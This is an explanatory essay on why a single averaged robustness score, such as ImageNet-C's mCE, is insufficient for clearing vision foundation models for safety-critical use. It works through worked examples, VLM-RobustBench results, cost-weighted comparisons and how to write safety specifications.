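# Why one robustness score is not enough to clear a vision foundation model for safety-critical use

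## What a robustness score measures

In computer vision, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input images differ from its training images. They may differ because of bad weather, a cheaper camera, a part of the world missing from the training images, or a person trying to make the model fail. A robustness score expresses this ability as a number, which researchers usually calculate by averaging the model's accuracy across many batches of altered or unfamiliar images.

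Such a number lets a reader compare twenty models from a single column. Readers may also be tempted to use it for the harder decision of whether a particular model is fit for a car, a border gate or a hospital. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025), a survey of the field, lists autonomous driving, biometric verification and medical image analysis among the safety-critical uses of computer vision.

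### Four kinds of robustness

Gupta and Passerone define robustness as reliable, stable and consistent performance "for specified inputs". The inputs need to be specified because people who use the word have at least four different sets in mind.

One set consists of corruptions, which are degradations of the image that nobody intended as an attack, such as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression. For example, if someone's hand moves while they photograph a dog, the picture comes out blurred. A person still recognises the dog at once, but a model that labels the sharp picture correctly may call the blurred one a sheep.

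Natural distribution shifts are harder to spot. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and it can occur even when every picture is sharp. Suppose a model learns to count deer in pictures from a wildlife camera in one valley in summer, and rangers then move the camera to another valley in winter. The background, the light and the animals' coats are all new to the model. Medical imaging has the same problem, with more serious consequences. Gupta and Passerone point out that patients, imaging protocols and equipment vary between datasets.

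Robustness across subgroups concerns how a model's errors are distributed across groups of people or things, even when the images are ordinary. A photo app that names household objects may do well on pictures from rich homes and badly on pictures from poor ones, where a stove or a toothbrush can look different. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its large image model scored 69.6 on images from the low-income group, 85.7 on those from the middle group and 90.9 on those from the high-income group. By region, the model scored 76.7 for Africa and 90.7 for Europe.

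The last kind of change is a deliberate attack, which a person chooses because it makes the model fail. A familiar example is putting a few stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system reads it as something else. Printed patches and stickers are among the most common physical attacks, according to Gupta and Passerone. Other attacks alter the pixels of a digital image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Some attackers have full access to the model's internals and others see only its outputs, so a robustness result against attacks means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and may change. The result also depends on how good the attack was, so careful testers run several.

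The four kinds overlap somewhat. For example, fog is a corruption when software adds it to a clear photograph, but part of a distribution shift when a car trained in Arizona drives through real fog. Still, the four kinds require different test images, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

### Vision foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In vision, the core is usually an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers describing its content. A smaller component uses those numbers for a particular task, such as naming an object, outlining a tumour or estimating a distance. Because many products can share one encoder, a weakness in it may appear in all of them.

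The families of vision encoders in use in 2026 differ mainly in how they were trained. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 encoders that spanned most of these approaches. CLIP-type encoders learn from images paired with text. CLIP itself was trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space and mismatched ones far apart (*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). SigLIP 2 is a newer encoder of this kind. DINOv2 and DINOv3 use no captions. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image, and so learns what stays constant between them. Masked-image models such as BEiT and MAE learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

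Segment Anything (SAM) has a narrower purpose, which is to outline the object at a point or in a box that the user provides. *SIGMA* (2026) attributes its ability to handle unfamiliar images to a training set on the scale of a billion examples. Vision-language models, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, join an image encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. These categories overlap. For example, the encoder inside DeepSeek-VL2 combines a SigLIP network with one from SAM, as *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) explains.

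The choice of family affects scores. In a 2026 contest on labelling outdoor scenes pixel by pixel, one entrant changed only how the encoder was trained, not its size, and the score moved by 4.7 points, according to *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026). Training without captions can also lower scores. On a traffic-sign test, DINOv3 scored 87.5, compared with 94.8 for PE, an encoder trained on images with text. DINOv3's developers attribute its difficulty with written characters to the lack of text in its training.

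### Averages and minimums

A test plan for any of these models consists of conditions. A condition might be heavy fog at night, images from one hospital, or one type of attack at one strength. Write $A(c)$ for the model's accuracy in condition $c$, meaning the probability that it classifies an image from that condition correctly. Average-case robustness is then the expected accuracy when conditions turn up in some chosen mix $P$:

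$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\,[A(c)] = \sum_{c} P(c)\,A(c)$$

Worst-case robustness is the lowest accuracy over a chosen set of conditions $S$:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c \in S} A(c)$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, and adversarial robustness as the minimum accuracy over all changes to the image smaller than some budget. Taken literally, the second formula applies one change to every image. An attacker who can choose a new change for each image will push accuracy at least as low. Even with no attacker, an evaluator can take the minimum over kinds of weather, hospitals or income groups.

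The average can depend heavily on the mix of conditions. Here are two invented models for a driving camera, with their accuracy in three kinds of weather and their average accuracy in two places. The inland city has 90% clear weather, 9% rain and 1% fog. The harbour has 50% clear weather, 20% rain and 30% fog.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Average, inland city | Average, harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
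| Model A | 95 | 85 | 40 | 93.6 | 76.5 |
| Model B | 88 | 84 | 70 | 87.5 | 81.8 |

Model A averages six points higher than the other model inland and five points lower at the harbour, though neither model has changed. An average is therefore incomplete without the mix of conditions used to calculate it. The models' minimum scores, 40 and 70, are the same in both places.

The minimum also depends on which conditions are in the set. If a mud-caked lens were added, both models might score close to zero, and the minimum would no longer separate them. An evaluator using worst-case scores therefore still has to decide which conditions count, but doesn't need to know how often each one occurs, which is often what evaluators know least about.

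### ImageNet-C

The best-known robustness score in vision is an average of a model's results on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this dataset by writing a program to degrade the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers. The program applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, giving 75 conditions that cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Some corruptions have obvious physical causes, such as motion blur from a moving camera or frost on a lens. Where it can, the program varies the degradation between images, so that no two get the same cloud of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C, because it was meant to test models on corruptions they had not seen in training.

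Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so the benchmark measures each one against a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values:

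$$\text{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

Researchers write both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a higher score means more errors than AlexNet. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported its score for each corruption, along with AlexNet's error rates. Multiplying ResNet-50's score for a corruption by AlexNet's error rate on it gives the share of images ResNet-50 got wrong, to within about half a percentage point.

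| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 error (%, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
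| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |

The corruption errors run from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur (the view through frosted glass). ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of unaltered images. Brightness changes raised that error rate by about eight percentage points, and glass blur raised it by about fifty. Each corruption's result is an average over five severity levels, from barely visible to extreme, so the error at the highest level will generally be above that average.

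Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes which corruptions look worst. ResNet-50's highest corruption error is on glass blur, followed by elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. Measured by the share of images it gets wrong, ResNet-50 does worst on impulse noise, and elastic distortion is among the milder corruptions. The two rankings differ because AlexNet performed fairly well on elastic distortion and very poorly on impulse noise. The adjustment is defensible for ranking models, but someone putting a camera on a vehicle wants to know how often the system will be wrong, which doesn't depend on how AlexNet performed in 2012.

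The mCE formula also implies a particular mix of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, but the mCE gives all 15 the same weight and treats the five severities alike before dividing by the baseline model's error. This is reasonable for a public benchmark, since no one set of frequencies would suit every user. The division changes the effective weights again, so one percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as one point on impulse noise. No real camera is likely to meet conditions in those proportions.

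Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in their abstract that the benchmark was "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". This is a claim about preference between models, not about whether any score is good enough for deployment. They also did not rely on the mCE alone. MSDNet and Multigrid, two designs that process an image at several scales at once, had almost the same mCE, at 73.6 and 73.3, but the separate noise results showed that Multigrid handled noise clearly better. They also computed the relative mCE, which counts only how far the error rises above its level on clean images. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness since 2012 had come from better accuracy in general.

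The mCE is still in use. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) called it the established metric for ImageNet-C. The main comparison of classifiers in *DINOv3* has a single column for ImageNet-C, where DINOv3 scores 19.6, PE 22.7 and SigLIP 2 30.0. All three scores would have been exceptionally good in 2019. But the models' ranking in that comparison depends heavily on the test. SigLIP 2 is slightly ahead of DINOv3 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 89.1% to 88.4%, and PE beats DINOv3 on a set of deliberately chosen hard photographs, 89.0% to 86.9%.

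The meaning of a low mCE has since changed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the 15 corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web data, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and over-compressed pictures. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with these corruptions more than a general ability to handle unexpected ones. To test this, they built six highly artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other photographs, and ran 58 models on them. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on some of the images. Accuracy fell well below the ImageNet-C level and varied much more between models. A model that handles fog because it has seen many foggy images is still useful in fog, but its score is weaker evidence of how it will handle conditions that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

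Is one robustness score, however carefully built, enough to clear a vision foundation model for work where a mistake can injure someone? If not, which results should an evaluator ask for instead, and how reliable are they?

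## How an average hides a failure

Suppose a carmaker must choose between two pedestrian detectors and has tested both in ten conditions, such as clear daylight, rain, low sun and fog. Detector A finds 95% of pedestrians in nine of the conditions but only 40% in fog. Detector B finds 88% in all ten. This hypothetical example shows how a sensible-looking average can lead to a bad choice, and why this can happen in more than one way.

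### Dilution

With equal weights, A's average is (9 × 95 + 40) / 10 = 89.5, and B's is 88. A scores higher even though it misses six of every ten pedestrians in fog. Fog is one of ten conditions, so scoring 55 points lower there reduces A's average by only 5.5 points. In general, if $n$ conditions have equal weight, a drop of $d$ points in one of them lowers the average by $d/n$. Making a benchmark more thorough by adding conditions therefore also makes its average less sensitive to a failure in any one of them.

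Weighting each condition by how often it occurs makes the average more realistic, but it also widens A's lead. Suppose 2% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. A's average is then 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40 = 93.9, while B's is still 88, so A's lead grows from 1.5 points to 5.9.

The arithmetic is correct. Of 10,000 pedestrians, A misses 610 and B misses 1,200, so a carmaker that weighs every miss equally should buy A. But the average doesn't show that, of the 200 pedestrians in fog, A misses 120 and B misses 24.

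An average can also hide failures in systems simpler than foundation models, such as the automatic braking already used in cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, compared crash rates for vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. According to its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), vehicles with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but it made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The abstract of the underlying study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, also reports no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or while the vehicle was turning. Each of these subsets contains fewer crashes, so the study could have missed a benefit there.

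An average can just as easily hide a failure on one group of people. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

### Offsetting

In the dilution examples, the failure still lowers the average a little. But an average can also rise while a model gets worse at something that matters, because a gain in one condition more than offsets a loss in another.

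*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) provides the classic demonstration. The researchers trained four versions of the same network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first on ordinary images and the second on images with random grain added, a common way to make a network more robust. The third underwent adversarial training, in which the training images include deliberate attacks on the network. The fourth used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes originally tuned for accuracy on clean images. They then tested all four on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the mCE row, where lower is better and the network trained on ordinary images is the reference.

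| | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |

Noise training raised the average by six points but lowered accuracy by 18 points in fog and by 25 points on low-contrast images. A developer who looked only at the average would have shipped the noise-trained network as an improvement, even to customers in foggy places.

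Yin and colleagues explain the tradeoff in terms of spatial frequency. An image combines broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies) with fine detail (high frequencies). Noise mostly disturbs the fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad patterns, which fog and contrast loss disturb. This explanation has limits. The researchers trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it to help in fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

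The trade is not inevitable. AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for 14 of the 15 corruptions and lost only two points on the other, pixelation, so its average was a fair summary. But a reader needs the separate results to see that only one of the two averages, 83 and 86, came with a large loss in fog.

In newer models, gains and losses also offset each other between individual images. When a corruption makes a model wrong about some images it had right, it may also make it right about some it had wrong, and accuracy reflects only the difference. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models on images with 19 types of corruption. They found that mild corruption could raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones, even as the models' confidence became a poorer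 guide to whether they were correct. They chose images on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so the effect is probably smaller on an ordinary test set.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions about driving, including whether the weather called for actions such as using headlights or slowing down. Some models tended to answer "yes" whatever the picture showed. This produced right answers at night, when "yes" is usually correct, and wrong ones on clear scenes. Overall accuracy largely hid the bias, but separating the questions by their correct answer made it obvious.

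### Weights that match no deployment

Every average has weights, even if its designer never thought about them. A plain average over tasks treats each task as equally important, as Burnell and colleagues note, and benchmark designers seldom justify equal weighting.

Whether the adversarially trained network in the table counts as more robust than the ordinary one depends on which average is used. Its average accuracy was four points better, but its mCE was eight points worse. Both numbers summarise the same 15 results. They differ because mCE divides by a reference model's errors, which changes the weight of each result, as it does on ImageNet-C. On brightness changes, adversarial training raised the error from 5.1% to 13.0%, or 2.6 times the reference. On impulse noise it cut the error from 45.7% to 31.2%, or 0.68 times the reference. In percentage points the gain on noise is nearly twice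 the loss on brightness, but as ratios the loss is much larger than the gain.

A set of corruptions can also contain several similar ones. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) compared two training methods with an identical mCE of 0.693 (on a scale where 1 is the reference). One adds patches of noise to training images, and the other replaces their textures so that the network has to rely on shape. With the noise corruptions left out, the noise method scored 0.718 and the texture method 0.699. The gap is small, but it would matter to a buyer whose cameras produce little noise, and it doesn't show in the overall mCE.

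The choice of weights hardly matters when the measures being combined rise and fall together. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) scores vision-language models on science questions with degraded images. Its index combines four measures: lost accuracy, worse calibration (how well confidence matches correctness), less variety in the answers, and the severity of new failures. Rehman and Shafique weight all four equally because they know of no theory that favours anything else. When they tried several other weightings, the scores correlated with the originals at about 0.95 to 0.99. However, they changed the weights on measures, whereas a deployment changes the weights on conditions and may put nearly all the weight on one. For detectors like A and B, whose results conflict, the choice of weights decides which one scores higher.

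The most consequential weight in an average is the zero given to every condition missing from the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), showed that this affects published progress on ImageNet-C. Researchers usually leave the benchmark's corruptions out of training, but a training method can still include image changes that look much the same. For example, networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of an image did better on motion blur, because shifted copies resemble a blur. Mintun and colleagues then built a new set of corruptions deliberately unlike the original ones. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new set, although some still beat the baseline. An improved average on a fixed list of corruptions therefore depends partly on which corruptions are on the list.

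Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a starker case in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, which examines a widely used score for route planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Driving on the correct side has a weight of zero. The researchers shifted each of 42 planned paths sideways into an oncoming lane, keeping the speed the same. The altered paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, and the mean score changed by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

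This omission matters more when developers train a system to raise the score. After such training, the ReCogDrive-2B planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so the decline isn't inevitable. A later version of the score includes driving direction, but any other measure with a weight of zero is still ignored.

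### Unequal costs

Even if we knew exactly how often each condition occurs, we would still need to know how much harm an error does in each. If the detector misses a pedestrian in clear daylight, the driver will often see the person and brake. The same miss is more likely to kill someone in fog, because the driver may not see the pedestrian until it is too late.

Set the cost of a miss outside fog at 1 and the cost of a miss in fog at $k$. The expected cost per pedestrian is the share of encounters in each condition, times the miss rate there, times the cost of a miss:

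$$\text{Cost}_A = 0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.60 \times k = 0.049 + 0.012k$$

$$\text{Cost}_B = 0.98 \times 0.12 + 0.02 \times 0.12 \times k = 0.1176 + 0.0024k$$

If a miss in fog does 100 times as much harm as a miss elsewhere, A's expected harm is 1.25 and B's is 0.36. B's is less than a third of A's, although A led by nearly six points on the frequency-weighted average. If $k$ is the ratio of harm from a miss in fog to harm from a miss elsewhere, the two models have equal expected harm when $0.0096k = 0.0686$, or $k \approx 7.1$. The carmaker should choose A if the ratio is lower than that and B if it is higher.

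The switching point depends on how common fog is. If fog made up 10% of encounters, B would be the better choice once a miss in fog was more than 1.3 times as bad as a miss elsewhere. If fog made up only 0.5%, the ratio would have to exceed 29. Nobody can say exactly what the ratio is, but the carmaker only needs to judge whether it is above or below 7, which is much easier.

The 27% figure is a reduction in the number of crashes, whether they cause minor injuries or deaths. But the dark, unlit roads on which IIHS found no benefit from pedestrian braking are unusually deadly. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in these conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

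Costs also differ between kinds of error. A detector that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there can cause a rear-end collision, and the example of A and B ignores this entirely. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, work out what accuracy assumes about such errors for any system that answers yes or no. They let $c$ be the relative cost of a false alarm and $1 - c$ that of a miss, and define a classifier's regret $R$ as its expected cost compared with perfect prediction. Accuracy then turns out to be a special case:

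$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - 2R \quad \text{when } c = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Anyone who ranks systems by accuracy therefore treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a miss. Flores and colleagues argue that the two are rarely equal. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects. Researchers still rely heavily on accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. At the third, a health conference, a measure of ranking quality was more common. When it is uncertain how much worse one error is than the other, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging regret over only the range of ratios that experts consider plausible.

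### VLM-RobustBench

Most of these problems appear together in *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026). The benchmark tested 11 openly available vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It altered images in 49 ways. Forty-two of these, such as blur, noise, rotation and darkening, came at low, middle and high severity, and seven were on-or-off changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 altered settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, university-style questions.

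Saxena and colleagues observe that mean accuracy can mask failures in particular settings, so they report several other quantities. All start from the drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy in one altered setting:

- The worst-case drop is the largest drop over all 133 settings.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of the 133 settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.
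- Worst@Low is the largest drop among the 42 low-severity settings, so it measures how badly a change that looks mild can hurt.

The paper also calculates an ImageNet-C-style mCE on MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. The table covers the nine models in the paper's main comparison. The mean drop and worst-setting accuracy follow from its published figures.

| Model (MMBench) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Mean drop (approx.) | Worst-case drop | Accuracy in worst setting | Severe-failure rate (%) | Worst@Low |
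|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 61.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 70.8 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 77.5 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 62.1 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 78.2 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 79.2 | 2.4 | 33.1 | 55.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 81.2 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 57.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
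| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 92.0 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 57.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 98.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

In tests by Saxena and colleagues, none of the nine models lost more than about 3.5 points on average across all settings, but each lost at least 26 points in its worst setting. That setting was the same for all nine models: software had enlarged the image sixfold, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. The average dilutes this result 133 to 1, so leaving the setting out would have reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's mean drop only from 2.5 points to 2.3. A product whose software enlarges every picture this way before the model receives it would always operate in that setting.

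The two smaller Qwen models rank differently depending on the summary score. The 8-billion-parameter model has the better mCE, 70.8 to 77.5, but its worst-case drop is larger, 30.2 points to 26.3, and it also does worse on the severe-failure rate and Worst@Low. Its mCE is better because it starts from higher clean accuracy, and mCE counts all errors, including those the model would have made without the alterations. On average, the alterations reduce its accuracy more than the smaller model's. In the worst setting, the smaller model is also more accurate, 62.1% to 60.0%, though this difference of about 18 questions could be due to chance.

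The mCE is still useful here. The Qwen models have the three best mCE scores and the three highest accuracies in the worst setting, and Gemma is last on both. The mCE is less reliable for the models in between. Molmo2-8B beats InternVL3.5-4B by 20 points on mCE, but its accuracy in the worst setting is about a point lower.

How bad an image looks to a person was also a poor guide to how much it lowered a model's score. Averaged over the nine models, mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by 1.6. (In the paper's breakdown by family, the Qwen models lost more from the brightness change, 4.0 points, but they still lost 7.0 from mild glass blur.) Glass blur even became less harmful as it got stronger. The expected pattern of larger drops at higher severity failed to hold for 30% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.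 An evaluator who checks only the most severe level, assuming that milder levels must be safer, could miss the worst result.

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is how these models process pictures. Most cut an image into small square patches, and glass blur, stretching and enlargement disturb the contents of each patch, whereas darkening leaves the shapes in place. Some of the losses may also come from the test itself. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, but the answer key stayed the same. A question about which object is on the left, for example, has a different correct answer in a mirrored picture.

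The benchmark also measures how much newly correct answers offset new errors. On MMBench at low severity, the alterations turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. The net loss was about 0.7 points, less than half the 1.8% that became wrong. For a safety case, the new errors matter in their own right, because a newly correct answer to one question does not undo the harm caused by an error on another.

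A model can look robust because it barely uses the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images from MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 31.5% to about 24%. Altering the images instead of removing them raised its accuracy by about half a point on average. The model's average drop on MMMU-Pro is therefore excellent, but it is almost no evidence about the model's vision.

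The opposite happened with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, and the version that answers directly scored 35.2%. With the images enlarged sixfold, the two scored about 27% and 26%. The reasoning version lost nearly all of its 15-point advantage, although its mean drop was only 3.8 points.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger commercial ones may have different weak points. But an average can hide failures in a model of any size.

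### Doesn't every decision reduce to one number?

There is a reasonable objection to all of this. The carmaker has to buy one detector, and to choose is to rank the options on a single scale. Expected cost, which settled the matter in favour of B, is itself one number. It is even a weighted average. Write $P(c)$ for the share of encounters in condition $c$, $k(c)$ for the cost of a miss there and $A(c)$ for the share of pedestrians found:

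$$\text{Expected cost} = \sum_c P(c)\,k(c)\,\bigl(1 - A(c)\bigr)$$

So what is wrong with averages?

Averaging is reasonable in itself, and the objection is correct that a decision needs some way to trade one condition against another. A carmaker who refuses to state the trade will still make it, but less carefully. The expected cost takes its weights from $P(c)$ and $k(c)$, which describe a particular car on particular roads. When a miss in fog costs 100 times as much as a miss elsewhere, fog carries about 67% of the total weight, although it accounts for 2% of encounters. The equal-weight average gives it 10%. A benchmark's designers couldn't have known to use 67%, and that figure would be wrong for most other buyers.

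The carmaker also can't calculate the expected cost from the published average. A detector that averages 89.5 over ten conditions might find every pedestrian in fog and 88.3% elsewhere, or none in fog and 99.4% elsewhere. If the nine other conditions are equally common, its expected cost could be anywhere from 0.11 to 2.01. B's cost of 0.36 falls inside that range, so the carmaker can't tell from the published average which detector is better. With the ten separate results, it can calculate the cost in a minute and repeat the calculation when its estimate of $k$ changes or it starts selling cars in a foggier country.

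A worst-case score doesn't replace the separate results either. B's minimum is 88 and A's is 40, so choosing by the minimum gives B, which happens to be right for this car. But it would also give B for a forklift in an indoor warehouse, where there is no fog and A would miss fewer than half as many people as B.

Developers often don't publish the results others would need to calculate the consequences of a model's errors in their own use. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, and they ask researchers to release the outcome for every test item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same request and presents an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items to show that such releases are feasible. Item-level results would also let a buyer group images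 in ways the benchmark's designers never considered, if someone has labelled the images for the relevant condition, such as fog.

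## Writing down what the system must withstand

Separate results for each condition are useful only if someone has decided which conditions matter and how well the system must perform in them. An evaluator should make those decisions before testing and record them in a specification. An evaluator who waits tends to choose conditions based on the available test images and set the pass mark based on the scores.

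### From the task to a minimum result

A specification starts with the task and its most harmful errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) identifies two hazards for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The system may miss a pedestrian, which could kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The paper sets a separate limit for each error. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. If the only limit were on total errors, a detector could meet it by producing fewer false detections while missing more pedestrians.

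The next step is to define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. People can disagree about whether fog is "light", so a numerical limit, such as visibility above 200 metres, is clearer. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which concerns software that finds runways from an approaching aircraft, covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the landing threshold, at angles of up to 3 degrees to either side.

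Within that domain, the evaluator lists the conditions the system can be expected to meet. For each condition, the evaluator needs to estimate how often it will occur, how severe it could be and how much harm an error would do. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 things that can degrade a car camera's picture, from scratches and vibration to a curved windscreen. It sorts these factors into five groups, gives each factor a few possible states, such as normal, low and high, and combines the states within each group. This produces 252 situations. Combining states across groups as well would produce more than 80 million. No one can test them all, so frequency and harm have to determine which combinations get tested. The paper leaves the method for choosing them to future work.

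Their list also includes malicious attacks as a single item, present or absent, which is a useful reminder but too vague to test. An evaluator needs a threat model for each attacker worth considering, because someone wearing a printed patch and someone who can alter the camera's digital feed require different tests. Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, which can become common as soon as someone publishes a working method. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority because it fell outside the safety process they were following. Leaving out an attacker can be reasonable, as long as the specification records the decision and the reason.

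The last step is to choose a measure and a minimum result for each condition. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive the minimum from a safety target. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images during the approach and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent, the chance of failure is

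$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

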